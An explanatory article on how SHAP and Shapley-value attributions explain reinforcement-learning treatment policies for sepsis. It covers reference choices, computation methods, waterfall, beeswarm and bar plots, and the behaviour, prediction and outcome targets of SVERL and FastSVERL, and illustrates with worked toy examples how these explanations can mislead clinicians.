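# SHAP explanations of reinforcement-learning treatment policies: what they show clinicians and where they mislead

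## Treatment policies, Shapley values and how to read the plots

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions using a numerical score of their results. It suits illnesses that change from hour to hour, because each treatment changes the condition that the next one must address. Researchers have often tested it in intensive care. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) found 21 papers from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on dosing.

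Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment or to a probability for each treatment. Liu and colleagues liken a policy to a clinical protocol that can take in more of the individual patient's details. Clinicians can read a protocol, but when the policy is a neural network, the rule is encoded in a great many numerical parameters, and reading them would not explain why the recommended dose went up.

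Researchers therefore often explain a policy post hoc, meaning after the learning phase and without requiring the policy itself to be readable (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A popular tool for this is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it for prediction models in general. SHAP divides one number, such as the probability that a policy will start a drug, among the model's inputs. Each input's share, which can be positive or negative, is its attribution.

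### One decision in intensive care

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by an infection. When a patient with sepsis has low blood pressure, the clinician has to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) treats this decision as a reinforcement-learning problem, using the records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a large public database of intensive-care stays.

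The state is the set of inputs that describe the patient at one decision time. Here it came from 47 recorded features, including vital signs and laboratory results, which the researchers gathered into four-hour intervals. The action is the treatment for the interval. They sorted the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of what physicians had given, which makes 25 combinations. The reward is the score after each step: zero until the last interval of the stay, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with a discount on later ones:

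$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 intervals, a survivor's +100 is worth about 51 at admission. In this cohort 21% of patients died, so the expected return of the physicians' own treatment is about 30.

A Q-value is the return that a model expects if the patient receives a given treatment now and a given policy decides everything afterwards. If the Q-value is 35 for a low dose of vasopressor and 28 for none, a policy that always takes the highest Q-value gives the low dose. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, finds such values by repeated correction:

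$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here *s* and *a* are the current state and treatment, *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state and α sets the size of each update. Each update moves the old estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best treatment in the next state. Over repeated updates, the −100 for a death in the last interval therefore affects the estimates for earlier decisions too.

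These values are predictions, and they can be far too optimistic. One of Gottesman and colleagues' estimates for their learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and an average stay below 6 intervals. The policy also depends on how researchers condense a patient's history into a state. When the same team grouped the measurements into 100 clusters and repeated the grouping from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. A SHAP plot describes one of these policies, and the plot for another policy learned from the same patients could look quite different.

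### Learning and judging a policy from old records

Nobody lets an untested program try doses on septic patients, so the policy is learned offline, from past records alone. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that these records may contain poor treatment. They also cover only what clinicians chose to do. The sickest patients mostly received aggressive treatment, and many of them still died. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for these patients, who had very high scores on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. The records included hardly any such patients who went untreated, so there was almost no evidence against a high Q-value for withholding treatment.

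Conservative Q-learning is an offline method that counters this error by lowering the Q-values of treatments with little support in the records. It reduces extrapolation beyond the data, but Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that it cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a policy would perform from the records of patients who received treatment under another policy. A large class of methods uses importance sampling, which gives patient *n* the weight

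$$w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and averages the weighted returns. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment at time *t*; the denominator is the probability that the clinicians would. Hospital records contain no such probability for clinicians. Researchers have to fit a clinician model to the recorded treatments (papers usually call it the clinicians' policy, or the behaviour policy), and the estimate depends critically on its precision, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019). An obviously bad policy can still score well. With one of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tried, never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy, because only patients who had received neither fluid nor vasopressor kept any weight, and they were the milder cases. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling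 with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a study of sepsis treatment, dispensed with statistical off-policy evaluation partly for this reason.

Effective sample size measures how many patients' worth of information remains after the reweighting. A policy that names a single treatment for every state gives zero weight to each patient whose clinicians departed from it even once. In the sepsis data, the test set held 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 of them had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays lasted 3.7 intervals, against 13 in the whole cohort. Even a policy that always took the physicians' most common action retained only 167 patients. These counts also overstate the effective sample size, because the remaining weights can be very uneven. If clinicians choose the matching dose half the time, a patient who matches over 13 intervals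 has a weight of 2¹³, or 8,192, and can outweigh almost everyone else. Zhao wants studies to report the effective sample size. A SHAP plot doesn't show it, and looks the same whether the evidence for the policy comes from 25 patients or 2,500.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. A party's value depends on how often it turns a losing coalition into a majority by joining it, and C does this as often as A or B.

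For a model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. Write *v(S)* for the output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The Shapley value of input *i*, out of *n* inputs in the full set *D*, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when input *i* is added to the inputs in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The sum is therefore the input's average contribution over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

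The values have a property called additivity, or local accuracy in the terms of Lundberg and Lee:

$$f(x) = v(\varnothing) + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the output with nothing known and the output for the actual patient. Of the divisions that do this, the Shapley value is the only one that also gives equal credit to inputs with equal contributions, gives nothing to an input that never changes the payoff, and, when two games are added together, gives each input the sum of its credits from the two.

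These guarantees concern the function *v*, which a treatment policy does not define. The policy needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose what to use when an input such as blood pressure is treated as unknown. The simplest method uses the value from another patient, called the reference patient.

Take an invented policy with two inputs. It starts a vasopressor with these probabilities:

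| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues receive too little oxygen. The patient has low pressure and high lactate, so the policy's output is 0.80. The reference patient has neither, with an output of 0.10. There are two orders:

- Pressure first: the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.30, then lactate takes it to 0.80. Pressure contributes 0.20 and lactate 0.50.
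- Lactate first: the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.20, then pressure takes it to 0.80. Lactate contributes 0.10 and pressure 0.60.

The averages are 0.40 for pressure and 0.30 for lactate. They add up to 0.70, which is the difference between 0.80 and 0.10.

### Changing the reference patient

If we instead compare the same patient with someone who already has low blood pressure but normal lactate, the starting probability is 0.30. Revealing the patient's blood pressure changes nothing in either order, because the reference patient's is also low, and revealing her lactate raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.80. Pressure therefore receives 0 and lactate 0.50. The policy and the patient haven't changed, but the explanation now shows why she is more likely to get the drug than another hypotensive patient, rather than a stable one. A clinician would be wrong to conclude from the 0 that the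 policy ignores blood pressure.

The central idea of *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) is that attributions explain an output in contrast to reference inputs. When there are many references, each attribution is an average over the comparisons with them. Suppose three quarters of the reference patients have neither abnormality and one quarter have low pressure only. Pressure then receives 0.30 and lactate 0.35, so lactate now ranks first. In this example the order flips once more than one in six reference patients has low pressure, which can easily happen unnoticed in an intensive-care unit.

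The starting point in this mixed comparison is 0.15, the average output for the reference patients. The policy does not output 0.15 for any patient. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that Shapley values explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, E(f(x)), and that there may be no real case with that average output for the reader to picture.

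SHAP tends to give an input little credit when most reference patients have a value similar to the patient's, even if the model relies heavily on that input. Merrick and Taly show this with a toy hiring model that recommends an applicant only if he is both male and a good lifter. Although the rule treats the two inputs alike, a standard SHAP method attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting for a man who lifts well, because 90% of the reference applicants are men and only half are good lifters. When reference values are drawn evenly from all combinations of the two inputs, each input receives 0.375. The analogous case for a sepsis policy would be an infection marker that nearly everyone in the cohort has.

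Even the coding of a variable can change its attribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use a linear model and a reference case in which every input is zero. Being male receives an attribution of 0 if zero stands for male, but −10 in an equivalent model where zero stands for female. They also note that the reference set can be chosen deliberately, for example from older men to ask why one older man has a higher risk of death than others like him. For a treatment policy, it seems better to decide on the comparison before selecting the patients, because software will return tidy numbers for any sample of the training records.

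Filling in unknown inputs with values from other patients can also create combinations that no real patient has. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes this danger, which grows when the inputs are correlated.

### How software computes the values

With 47 inputs there are 2⁴⁷ sets of known inputs, about 141 trillion. That is too many to apply the formula directly, and the SHAP methods differ mainly in how they avoid doing so.

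KernelSHAP works with any model. It samples the sets, fills in the unknown inputs with values from reference patients, runs the model on the resulting composites and fits a weighted linear regression in which each input counts as 1 if known and 0 if not. The regression coefficients are the attributions. Sets in which almost nothing or almost everything is known get the largest weights. The sets with nothing known and everything known have infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the model's output for both and so ensures additivity. In the first vasopressor comparison, the regression must equal 0.10 with neither input known and 0.80 with both known, and come as close as possible to 0.30 and 0.20 with only one known. This gives 0.40 for pressure and 0.30 for lactate, the same as from the two orders. When the method samples only some of the sets, repeated runs differ slightly,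 and with a small sample they may differ enough to change the ranking.

TreeSHAP explains models made of decision trees. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used the branching structure to compute exact values in time that grows moderately with the size of the trees, whereas computing time for the general formula grows exponentially. TreeSHAP has two versions, and researchers do not always report which one they used. The interventional version takes an explicit set of reference patients and is exact for that set. The path-dependent version has no separate reference set. When it reaches a branch that depends on an unknown input, it follows both sides and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. The training cohort therefore serves as the reference by default, and Chen and colleagues class the result as a biased estimate of the quantity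 it approximates. Neither version applies directly to a neural-network policy, so researchers must first train a surrogate model, made of trees, that imitates the policy.

DeepSHAP is for neural networks. It compares each layer's activity for the patient with its activity for each reference patient, passes the differences back from the output to the inputs by fixed rules, and averages the results. It is fast and gives the same answer every time, but that answer is approximate because the rules treat the network's non-linear parts as linear. Repeating the run will not reveal the error.

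Chen and colleagues recommend that any analysis state how it handled unknown inputs, which reference set it used and how it estimated the Shapley values. They recommend that analyses using random sampling also discuss whether the estimates converged. For a treatment policy, it would also help to state which output the values explain, because each set of Shapley values explains a single number and a policy with 25 treatments has 25 probabilities and 25 Q-values. Explaining a choice of treatment is a different task from explaining a predicted return.

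### Three plots

The invented policy is small enough for one table to show everything that the usual plots contain. This table gives the attributions for all four kinds of patient, first against a reference patient with neither abnormality and then against one with low pressure only.

| Patient | Output | Pressure (reference: neither) | Lactate (reference: neither) | Pressure (reference: low pressure) | Lactate (reference: low pressure) |
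|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Low pressure only | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High lactate only | 0.20 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.40 | +0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A waterfall plot explains one decision. It starts at the average output for the reference patients, often labelled "base value" or E[f(x)], and adds one bar per input until it reaches the output for the patient. For the patient with both abnormalities, compared with a reference patient who has neither, the plot starts at 0.10, rises by 0.40 for pressure to 0.50, then by 0.30 for lactate to 0.80. Inputs that lower the probability would have bars in the opposite direction.

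A reader could mistake the middle level of 0.50 for the policy's output for a patient with low pressure alone, which is 0.30. The bars also do not predict the effect of a change. If the pressure returned to normal and the lactate stayed high, the output would drop by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20, but the bar for pressure is 0.40. This is because the two inputs interact. Low pressure alone adds 0.20 and high lactate alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70, and SHAP splits the extra 0.40 equally between them. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per input merges an input's own effect with its interactions, and they offer a separate set of interaction values that keeps the two apart. A clinician who sees only a waterfall plot cannot tell whether the policy reacts to low pressure itself or mainly to low pressure with a raised lactate.

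A beeswarm plot shows many decisions at once. Each input has a row, and each decision is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour is the input's value, usually red for high and blue for low. If the dots for high lactate lie to the right, high lactate goes with a higher output. The plot also shows whether an input has a small effect in nearly every decision or a large one in a few. It does not show which dots in different rows belong to the same patient, so combinations are hard to see. For a treatment policy, a patient contributes one dot per row for every interval, so someone who stayed for 40 intervals has ten times as many dots as someone who stayed for four. It helps to check the horizontal axis first, because the same number means different things on a scale of probability and on a scale of expected return.

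A bar chart of global importance shows the mean absolute attribution of each input over many decisions. The bottom row of the table gives these means. Pressure ranks above lactate (0.15 to 0.10) when the reference patient has neither abnormality, but lactate ranks above pressure (0.20 to 0.15) when the reference patient has low pressure. Two papers that used different reference patients could therefore publish opposite rankings for the same policy and the same set of patients.

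The bars have no sign, so an input that raises the dose by 0.2 in half the decisions and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half has the same bar as one that always raises it by 0.2. Averaging also makes large but rare effects look small. Suppose an allergy changes the output by 0.50 in 2% of decisions and a routine measurement changes it by 0.02 in all of them. The allergy has a global importance of 0.01, half that of the routine measurement, although it may determine the treatment for patients who have it. Lundberg and colleagues looked for such effects in a general-population model of mortality and found uncommon risk factors with large effects.

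### Questioning a surprising input

All three plots are best used to find out which inputs a model responds to, so that a clinician can challenge any that should not affect the recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this kind of inspection because a policy that depends on clinically irrelevant inputs may well be faulty. If a vasopressor policy responded to the day of the week, for example, someone should check whether the records reflect weekend staffing. Gottesman and colleagues also suggest changing an input and checking whether the recommendation moves in the expected direction. This is a useful second step because it does not depend on how SHAP divides the effect of an interaction between inputs.

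A list of sensible inputs does not show that the policy uses them sensibly, and Zhao cautions that "post-hoc plausibility is not evidence of causal faithfulness". For example, if the SOFA score was among the inputs to the policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, a bar chart could have ranked it high, and a clinician might have found that reassuring. A beeswarm plot for the treatment dose would have been more likely to expose the problem, by showing the dots for high scores below zero, meaning that high scores lowered the recommended dose.

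Some faults probably wouldn't show up in any of these plots. Gottesman and colleagues also trained a policy that decided only whether to intubate patients (place a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The policy had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend, so its attributions would presumably have highlighted ordinary signs of severe illness. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

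## Explaining the action, the predicted value or the outcome

Researchers have applied SHAP both to the probabilities with which a policy chooses its treatments and to Q-values and other predicted returns. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, examined what the two kinds of attribution mean. They concluded that attributions for a policy explain its choices, while attributions for a value function explain neither its choices nor its results. They called their approach SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). In 2025 Beechey and colleagues extended it into a framework with three targets:

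- Behaviour is the probability that the policy chooses a particular treatment.
- Prediction is the return that a value function estimates.
- Outcome is the return that the policy obtains when it has to choose without some of the inputs.

The targets differ in the function *v(S)* that goes into the Shapley formula, which the framework calls the characteristic function. For behaviour it is

$$v_{\text{beh}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid s') \,\big|\, s'_S = s_S\bigr]$$

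Here *s* is the patient's state, *a* is the treatment and π(*a* | *s′*) is the probability that the policy chooses *a* in state *s′*. The average covers the states that occur under the policy and match *s* on the known inputs, weighted by how often each state occurs. For example, if *a* is a vasopressor and the only known input is a lactate of 4, then *v* is the average probability that the policy chooses a vasopressor across all states with a lactate of 4.

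There are other ways to work out what a policy would do without an input. Researchers could train a new policy on the remaining inputs, but it would solve a different problem and might have little to do with the original policy. They could feed the original policy a code for "missing", but it would respond sensibly only if its training had included that code. Beechey and colleagues prefer the average because it works for any trained policy. They also prove that, of all rules that use only the known inputs, the average has the smallest mean squared difference from the policy's own probabilities.

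For prediction, an estimated value replaces the probability:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(s') \,\big|\, s'_S = s_S\bigr]$$

For the outcome, the formula is

$$v_{\text{out}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \,\big|\, s_t = s\bigr]$$

where μ is an altered policy. In state *s* it chooses treatments with the probabilities *v*<sub>beh</sub>(*S*), and in every other state it follows the original policy with all inputs available.

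Explanations of the predicted value and of the outcome are easy to confuse because both concern the return. An explanation of the predicted value shows how an estimate of the return changes when it is made without some of the patient's data. The policy still uses all the data, so the treatment stays the same. An explanation of the outcome withholds the data from the policy itself, which may then choose another treatment, and the patient may do worse.

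The 2025 framework illustrates this with a vehicle that passes two junctions. A sign at each one shows the direction and the distance to the destination. Every move costs 1 and arrival earns 10. At the first junction the sign points right, although the road to the left is just as short. At the second junction the sign points left, and a right turn leads off the map. Either item on the sign is enough to identify the junction, so direction and distance share the credit equally. Each of them receives:

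| | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +0.25 | +2.5 |

Without the sign at the first junction, the vehicle would turn right only half the time. The sign therefore affects the vehicle's behaviour but not the outcome, because both roads take the same number of moves. The predictions are negative because the expected return at this junction is 8, below the average of 8.5 for the two junctions. At the second junction, without the sign, the vehicle would leave the map half the time, and its expected return would fall from 9 to 4.

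A clinical equivalent of the first junction would be a policy that uses a blood test to choose between two equally effective antibiotics. The test would have a large attribution for the policy's behaviour and none for the outcome.

### Two games in which value attributions mislead

The clearest example in the 2023 paper is a grid two squares wide and three high. The agent (the program that makes the decisions) starts in the bottom row and finishes in the top row. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and reaching the top row adds 10. The best move is always north, so the agent could ignore both of its coordinates, *x* and *y*, without losing any reward.

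The return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. Beechey and colleagues calculated attributions for the Q-value of moving north. For the bottom-left square, the numbers are:

| Known inputs | Predicted return | Probability of north | Return obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 1 | 8 |
| *x* only | 8.5 | 1 | 8 |
| *y* only | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| *x* and *y* | 8 | 1 | 8 |

With neither input known, the agent could be in any of the four squares, and the average predicted return is 8.5. Knowing *x* doesn't change this average, because each column has one square in each row. Knowing *y* places the agent in the bottom row and lowers the prediction by 0.5, whether or not *x* is known, so for the predicted return *y* receives −0.5 and *x* receives 0. For behaviour and outcome, both receive 0. The −0.5 reflects only that the bottom row is further from the goal, but someone who saw it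 might conclude that the agent adjusts its moves to its height in the grid.

In a tic-tac-toe example, the error is the opposite, and an essential input receives no attribution. The agent plays an opponent that never makes a mistake, so it can only draw, which scores 0, or lose, which scores −1. In the example position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block the third square. Since a perfect agent always draws, its value function predicts 0 for every position. The average of these predictions is also 0, so all nine squares receive an attribution of 0.

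In an explanation of the outcome, the opponent's two marks receive the highest attributions, because an agent that could not see them would choose its move from an average over other positions and would sometimes fail to block.

A very successful treatment could have the same effect on a value function. Suppose a policy gives glucose to every patient whose blood sugar is low, and they all do as well as everyone else. The predicted return would be the same at every blood-sugar level, so SHAP would give blood sugar no credit, even though patients would die if the policy did not have that measurement.

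Both games are extreme cases, and Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that problems with a constant best action or a constant value are uncommon. But they also compared value attributions with outcome attributions in every state of a random 80-state grid and found differences throughout.

Value attributions sometimes match decisions. The 2025 framework includes a dice game in which the player can re-roll either of two dice, both or neither, and earns a reward if they add up to at least 10. The best policy re-rolls every die that shows 4 or less, and these are exactly the dice with a negative attribution for the predicted return. A low die worsens the player's prospects, and the player can re-roll it. Similarly, low blood pressure worsens a patient's prospects, and a vasopressor can raise it. But treatment can't change many of the inputs that predict death, such as age.

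### Age and the decision to start a vasopressor

A hypothetical value function estimates a patient's chance of survival if a clinician starts a vasopressor now and if the clinician waits. In a younger patient, Q(start) is 0.9 and Q(wait) is 0.6. Older age lowers both values by 0.5.

| | Q(start) | Q(wait) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Older patient | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
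| Attribution of age for the older patient, with the younger as reference | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The policy recommends starting the drug in both patients, and by the same margin. A waterfall plot of Q(start) for the older patient would still contain a long negative bar for age, because the model predicts that older people die more often whatever the treatment. A clinician could easily misread the bar as showing that age makes the policy less likely to recommend the drug. A plot of the state's value, which is the higher of the two Q-values, would contain the same bar.

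Now suppose a slow heart rate lowers Q(start) by 0.2 and raises Q(wait) by 0.2. An older patient with a slow heart rate then has a Q(start) of 0.2 and a Q(wait) of 0.3, so the policy waits. In the plot of Q(start), age receives −0.5 and heart rate −0.2, which makes age look more than twice as important. In a plot of Q(start) − Q(wait), age receives 0 and heart rate −0.4, which reflects that the slow heart rate alone reverses the decision.

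Clinicians reading trials distinguish prognostic factors from effect modifiers. A prognostic factor is associated with a better or worse course under any treatment, whereas an effect modifier changes how much a treatment helps. A SHAP plot of one Q-value doesn't separate the two, and strong prognostic factors such as age will often dominate it.

Shapley values are linear, so researchers who already have attributions for both Q-values can subtract one set from the other, provided both sets use the same reference patients. With 25 treatments, they also have to choose which two to compare. It seems sensible to compare the recommended treatment with the runner-up to explain why it was preferred, and with no treatment to explain why the patient needs treatment at all.

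### When the output is a single dose

Explaining the policy's probabilities avoids the problem with age, but the probability of one treatment is still only part of the decision. In the 2025 framework's four-square example, an agent moves clockwise and observes the number and colour of its square. Two squares are green, and the policy moves north in one and west in the other. In the square where north is right, colour receives +0.125 for both north and west. A plot for north alone would show that colour raises the probability of the right move, but not that it raises the probability of a wrong move by the same amount.

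Inputs can rank differently depending on whether the explanation is of the action or the outcome. In another grid, Beechey and colleagues found a square where *x* contributed more than *y* to the probability of the best move, but both contributed equally to the outcome. Knowing *x* also made the worst move more likely. In sepsis, an input could similarly make both the best dose and a dangerous one more likely, and harmless alternatives less likely.

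The probabilities of all treatments add up to 1, so each input's attributions across the treatments add up to 0. A reader who sees only one of the 25 plots cannot tell which treatments an input made less likely.

A single plot that explains the number of the chosen treatment is not a valid substitute for the 25 plots, because SHAP has to average outputs and, as Beechey and colleagues point out, averaging is meaningless for separate actions. Suppose software numbers the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor from 0 to 24, running through the five vasopressor levels for each level of fluid. If half of the reference patients receive neither (0) and the other half receive the highest dose of both (24), the average is 12, the code for a medium dose of both, which the policy gives to nobody. An increase of 1 usually means one more step of vasopressor, but going from 4 to 5 means switching from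 the highest dose of vasopressor without fluid to the lowest dose of fluid without vasopressor. Numbering the combinations in another order would change the attributions even though the recommended treatments would stay the same.

For policies that draw a continuous dose from a bell curve of fixed width, the 2025 framework explains the mean dose. Doses in millilitres can be averaged, but the average over reference patients may be a dose that no patient receives, such as 5 ml if half of them get nothing and half get 10 ml. Dose levels are an intermediate case. They are ordered, but in the sepsis example they are quartiles, so one step up can be a small increase in millilitres at the low end and a very large one at the top.

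Explaining only the chosen treatment also doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose an input reduces the difference between Q(start) and Q(wait) from 0.3 to 0.01. The policy still starts the drug, so the input's attribution for the choice is 0 when the baseline is a patient who differs only in this input. A clinician would probably want to know that the decision was nearly a tie.

Averaging signed attributions over many patients can also hide an input's influence. Beechey and colleagues prove that each input's attributions for behaviour and prediction average to zero over the states that occur under the policy. In the grid where north is always best, for example, *y* receives −0.5 in the two bottom squares and +0.5 in the two middle squares. Outcome attributions need not cancel. Bar charts of global importance avoid cancellation by averaging absolute values.

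### Hiding an input once or at every decision

Outcome attributions come closest to showing whether an input helps patients. Their size depends on how long the policy goes without the input, as another grid from the 2025 framework can show.

The grid is two squares wide and four high, and the square above the bottom-left corner is missing. The agent starts in either bottom square. From the bottom left, it has to move east once and then north three times, for a return of 6. From the bottom right, it moves north three times, for a return of 7. An impossible move reduces the return by 1 and leaves the agent where it was.

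Consider the bottom-right square, where north is correct. Over many games the agent spends one seventh of its time in the bottom-left square, where it moves east, and the rest in squares where it moves north. The calculation has four steps:

- With neither coordinate, it moves north with probability 6/7 and wastes an occasional move to the east. Its return is 6.83.
- With *x* only, it knows that it is in the right-hand column, where north is always correct. Its return is 7.
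- With *y* only, it knows that it is in the bottom row and might be in the left corner. The probability of north drops to 2/3 and the return to 6.5.
- With both, its return is 7.

The Shapley formula then attributes +0.33 to *x* and −0.17 to *y*. The negative value means that learning *y* worsens the agent's performance on average over the two orders, because knowing *y* without *x* makes the wrong move more likely.

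In the bottom-left square, the outcome and prediction attributions have opposite signs, and both are correct. The outcome attributions are +4 for *x* and +2 for *y*, because an agent that can't observe its position keeps trying to move into the gap. The prediction attributions for the same policy are about −1.2 and −0.5, because no other starting point is further from the goal.

In these calculations, the agent lacks a coordinate only in the square being explained. In 2023 Beechey and colleagues also defined a version in which it lacks the coordinate at every decision from then on. For the bottom-right square, this version lowers the return with neither coordinate from 6.83 to 6.5. The return with only *y* stays at 6.5, because *y* is useful in the higher rows even though it misleads the agent in the bottom one. The attribution of *y* therefore changes from −0.17 to 0, and that of *x* from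 +0.33 to +0.5.

Hiding lactate from a sepsis policy at one decision is like losing one blood sample, while hiding it at every decision is like using the same policy in a hospital that no longer measures lactate. Neither shows whether measuring lactate is worthwhile, because a new policy trained without it might do just as well using other signs.

Either calculation is hard to carry out in medicine. In a game, researchers can run the altered policy and record the score. For patients, they would need a trustworthy simulator or an off-policy estimate for every altered policy. Very few patients in the sepsis records could be used to evaluate even one learned policy, so such data seem very unlikely to reveal the effect of one missing input at one decision. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes.

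### One decision and a course of treatment

SHAP attributions for an action take the patient's current state as given, even though earlier treatment helped to produce it. Suppose a patient has a high lactate at eight in the morning and the policy gives fluid because of it. By noon the blood pressure is normal, and the policy does not start a vasopressor. A SHAP plot for noon would attribute that decision to the normal blood pressure. But if the morning lactate had been missing, the policy might have withheld the fluid, and the blood pressure might have stayed low enough for the patient to need a vasopressor. So the morning lactate could have determined the noon decision without appearing in the noon plot. Adding up the plots for the whole stay would not reveal this, because each plot starts from the state that earlier treatment helped to produce.

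A plot for one decision also doesn't show when the policy would stop the drug or how much the patient would receive in total. A Q-value includes everything that happens later, but it is a single number that SHAP divides among inputs, not over time. A bar of −0.5 for age is the same whether the predicted additional deaths occur within hours or after three weeks. Hiding an input at every later decision captures its total effect on the return but doesn't show which later treatments changed.

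Beechey and colleagues warn that attributions do not reveal causal mechanisms or the internal reasoning behind a choice, and that the explanations people tend to build on them need testing. In their Minesweeper example, some unopened squares with mines had negative outcome attributions. A likely reason was that seeing an unopened square made the agent more inclined to open it. They checked this explanation against the behaviour attributions, which supported it.

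A mistake in the 2023 paper also shows how easily a plausible story comes to mind. The paper accidentally swapped the attributions of two coordinates in a taxi game and then explained the swapped values. The 2025 framework corrects the mistake and notes that the explanation had considered only some of the possible sets of known inputs. Plausible stories may come even more easily for clinical inputs, because a physician can usually think of a reason why a measurement should matter.

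### FastSVERL: estimating the attributions with neural networks

These attributions can be calculated exactly only for small games. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduced FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate them. It needs two networks to explain behaviour.

The first network estimates *v(S)*. It learns to predict the policy's probability for a treatment from a state in which some inputs are masked, meaning replaced with a value that never occurs in the data. Many states look identical after masking, so the best prediction is the average of their probabilities, which is the definition of *v*<sub>beh</sub>(*S*).

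The second network receives the complete state and a treatment, and outputs one attribution per input. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i(s,a)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

over many states, treatments and sets of inputs. In other words, the attributions of the inputs in *S* should add up to the change that *S* brings about. This is the regression behind KernelSHAP, except that one network learns the answers for all states together. A final correction spreads any remaining discrepancy equally over the inputs so that the attributions add up exactly. Once trained, the network explains a new decision almost immediately.

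Explaining outcomes requires another network to estimate the return of the altered policies. This network is also given the state being explained and the set of known inputs, because otherwise each combination of the two would have to be learned separately. FastSVERL uses the version in which the policy lacks inputs in only one state, so it does not explain a whole course of treatment either.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy of the outcome explanations in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which on a probability scale would be enough to change the ranking of many inputs. Errors also accumulated when networks learned from an earlier network's estimates, making them less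 accurate than networks that learned from exact values.

One variant omits the first network and instead, at each training step, uses a single randomly drawn state that matches the known inputs. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. The variant may be harder to use with laboratory results because two patients rarely have exactly the same measurements.

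The largest games had 24 to 36 inputs, about as many as many clinical policies, and up to at least 280 billion states. Training for behaviour reliably settled after roughly 0.7 to 1.3 million updates across ten runs. Nobody can calculate exact attributions for games this large, so the result shows that training is stable but not that the attributions are accurate. In one position from the largest game, the guesses that narrowed down the code received the highest attributions and the empty rows received none. This is reassuring, but it is only one example.

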